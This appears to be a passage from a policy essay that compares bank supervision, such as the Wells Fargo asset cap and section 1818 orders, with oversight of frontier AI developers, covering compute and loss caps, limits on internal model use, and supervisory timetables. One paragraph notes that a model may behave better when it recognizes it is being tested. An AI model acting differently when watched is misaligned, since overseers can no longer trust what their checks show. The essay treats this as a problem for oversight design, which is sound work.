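Training computation is a weak guide to what a model can do, though it is the obvious quantity to cap because chips and electricity are hard to hide. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is the threshold in both California's law and the FRONTIER bill. If training methods became three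 times as efficient in a year, a developer held to 10^26 operations could build a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 the year before.

In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Someone replied that the disclosure covered only "most" models, and that Anthropic's strongest ones may have needed more. Both points seem right. A threshold can still identify the leading companies, since one large model is enough to cross it, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is.

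Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss, which takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could make its model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

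| What to cap | How well an overseer could measure it | What the cap would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train a model | Well | Better algorithms |
| Pretraining loss | Well, on an agreed set of texts | Gains from later training |
| Computing time for research on capabilities | Within about 6 percent, with strong audits | Work that the company labels as something else |
| Copies and running time of a named model | Fairly well, if logs are complete | Unlogged use and stolen copies |
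| Release of new models | Very well | Models the company uses only itself |

The closest equivalent to Wells Fargo's assets is the computing time an AI developer spends on capabilities research. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a developer cuts this research from 66 percent of its computing to 20 percent and uses 51 percent to serve customers, so it could keep earning money. A cap set as a percentage would loosen quickly, though. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If the developer's total computing grew that fast, after about 15 months the 20 percent cap would allow as much capabilities research as the developer did before the cut. The overseer should therefore cap the number of chip-hours, just as the Fed set a fixed dollar amount for Wells Fargo.

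Even that would limit only the companies under supervision. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

These limits on future research do little if the dangerous model already exists. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. A ban on new training that December would not have affected any of the three.

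An existing model can also do more with more computing time per task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. So a freeze needs to cover how many copies of a model run, for how long and for what purpose. The equivalent for a bank would be a limit on how it uses the assets it already has.

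The overseer would probably need one limit to contain the danger and another to put pressure on the company. At Halden, the limit on internal use contained the danger, but the company could have tolerated it for months while selling its older models. If the overseer had blocked its next release, Halden would have lost customers every week, much as Wells Fargo did under the asset cap.

AI also has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio, which can trigger sanctions automatically. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* concedes that there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is. Anthropic's September measurements are a possible start. They cover how much AI research AI itself does, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from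 under 1 percent in February, but Claude models supplied the ratings behind that estimate. An overseer should not tie a sanction to a number that the company can adjust, because Silicon Valley Bank improved its liquidity test results by changing its own assumptions.

### Bank timetables and AI progress

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If the trend holds, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in *m* months. The table applies this formula to several intervals in bank supervision.

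| Interval | Days | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Time a bank has to respond to an OCC finding | 30 | 1.2 times |
| One quarterly review | 90 | 1.8 times |
| OCC target for proposing an order | 180 | 3.1 times |
| Larkfield, from finding to signed order | 388 | 12 times |
| A Fed finding left open for two years | 730 | 100 times |

A model's danger doesn't grow in proportion to its time horizon, and a developer's controls may improve too. But a finding about one model could be obsolete by the time an order arrives, because the company would be using its successor. Bank timetables are therefore too slow for sanctions meant to contain a danger. Section 1818 already lets bank supervisors issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, so the law is not the main obstacle. Most of the delay at Silicon Valley Bank came from internal consultation.

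Officials who have three days to decide will sometimes restrict a model over a harmless fault, so an urgent limit should lapse quickly unless a panel renews it. Lifting a limit can also be faster than in banking, because examiners can test a software control thousands of times in a day, whereas Wells Fargo had to show that the habits of more than 200,000 employees had changed. But a model may behave better than usual if it recognizes a test, so some checks have to use records of ordinary work.

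### Founders with voting control

If the panel had found the proof it lacked and banned Halden's founder and chief executive, who holds 51 percent of the votes, the founder could have elected a friendly board the next week and run the company through it. At Wells Fargo, the Fed could negotiate the departure of four directors because no shareholder had the votes to bring them back.

Under section 1818, a person whom a supervisor has banned from banking also may not vote for a bank's directors. An AI law could likewise bar a banned founder from voting and give the founder's votes to an independent trustee until the ban ends. The founder would keep the shares and any profit from them. Because a trustee with 51 percent of the votes could replace the whole board, a court should appoint the trustee and limit what the trustee may do.

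Without such a law, an overseer can remove directors but can't stop the founder from choosing the next ones. It would have to rely on limits on models, which apply no matter who sits on the board.

### Political misuse and foreign rivals

A government could use these powers to punish companies it dislikes or to favor its friends. This worry is reasonable, given that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic came while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. The ban on individuals is especially open to abuse, because a president could use it to remove an executive who refuses a request.

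But officials had no graduated sanctions in June 2026 and still took two models off the market. A law that requires written evidence, a hearing and an exit test would have made it harder to do that for a bad reason. Several officials with fixed terms should vote on the severe measures. Every company should face the same examinations, so that outsiders can compare how the overseer treats each one. These protections are weak if the president can dismiss the officials at will. In that case it would be safer to give the overseer only the milder measures and leave removal and suspension to the courts.

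The overseer could also become too friendly with the companies. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give public interest groups a formal role in enforcement to counter this. Baldwin and Black report doubts that such groups would represent the public and concerns that they might cause deadlock. In AI, these groups would also need access to secrets that could help an attacker. Publishing findings after the company has fixed the problem would give them information to act on at less risk.

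The other common objection is that sanctions on US developers help China. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The leading open-weight model on that measure comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company. A 58-day limit like Halden's would use up less than a third of that lead if Halden were the only US company at the frontier, and much less if other US companies were close behind. A freeze as long as the Wells Fargo cap, which lasted more than seven years, would far outlast the lead.

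China also has less computing power to exploit a pause. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate covers only these two sites, and China could narrow the gap with better algorithms.

The short lead weakens the case for restricting releases. If a downloadable model will have the same hacking skills in half a year, keeping a US model off the market gives people only that long to repair vulnerable software. The case for controls inside a company remains just as strong, because a developer that can't stop its own executives from secretly using a model probably can't stop a foreign spy from stealing it either.
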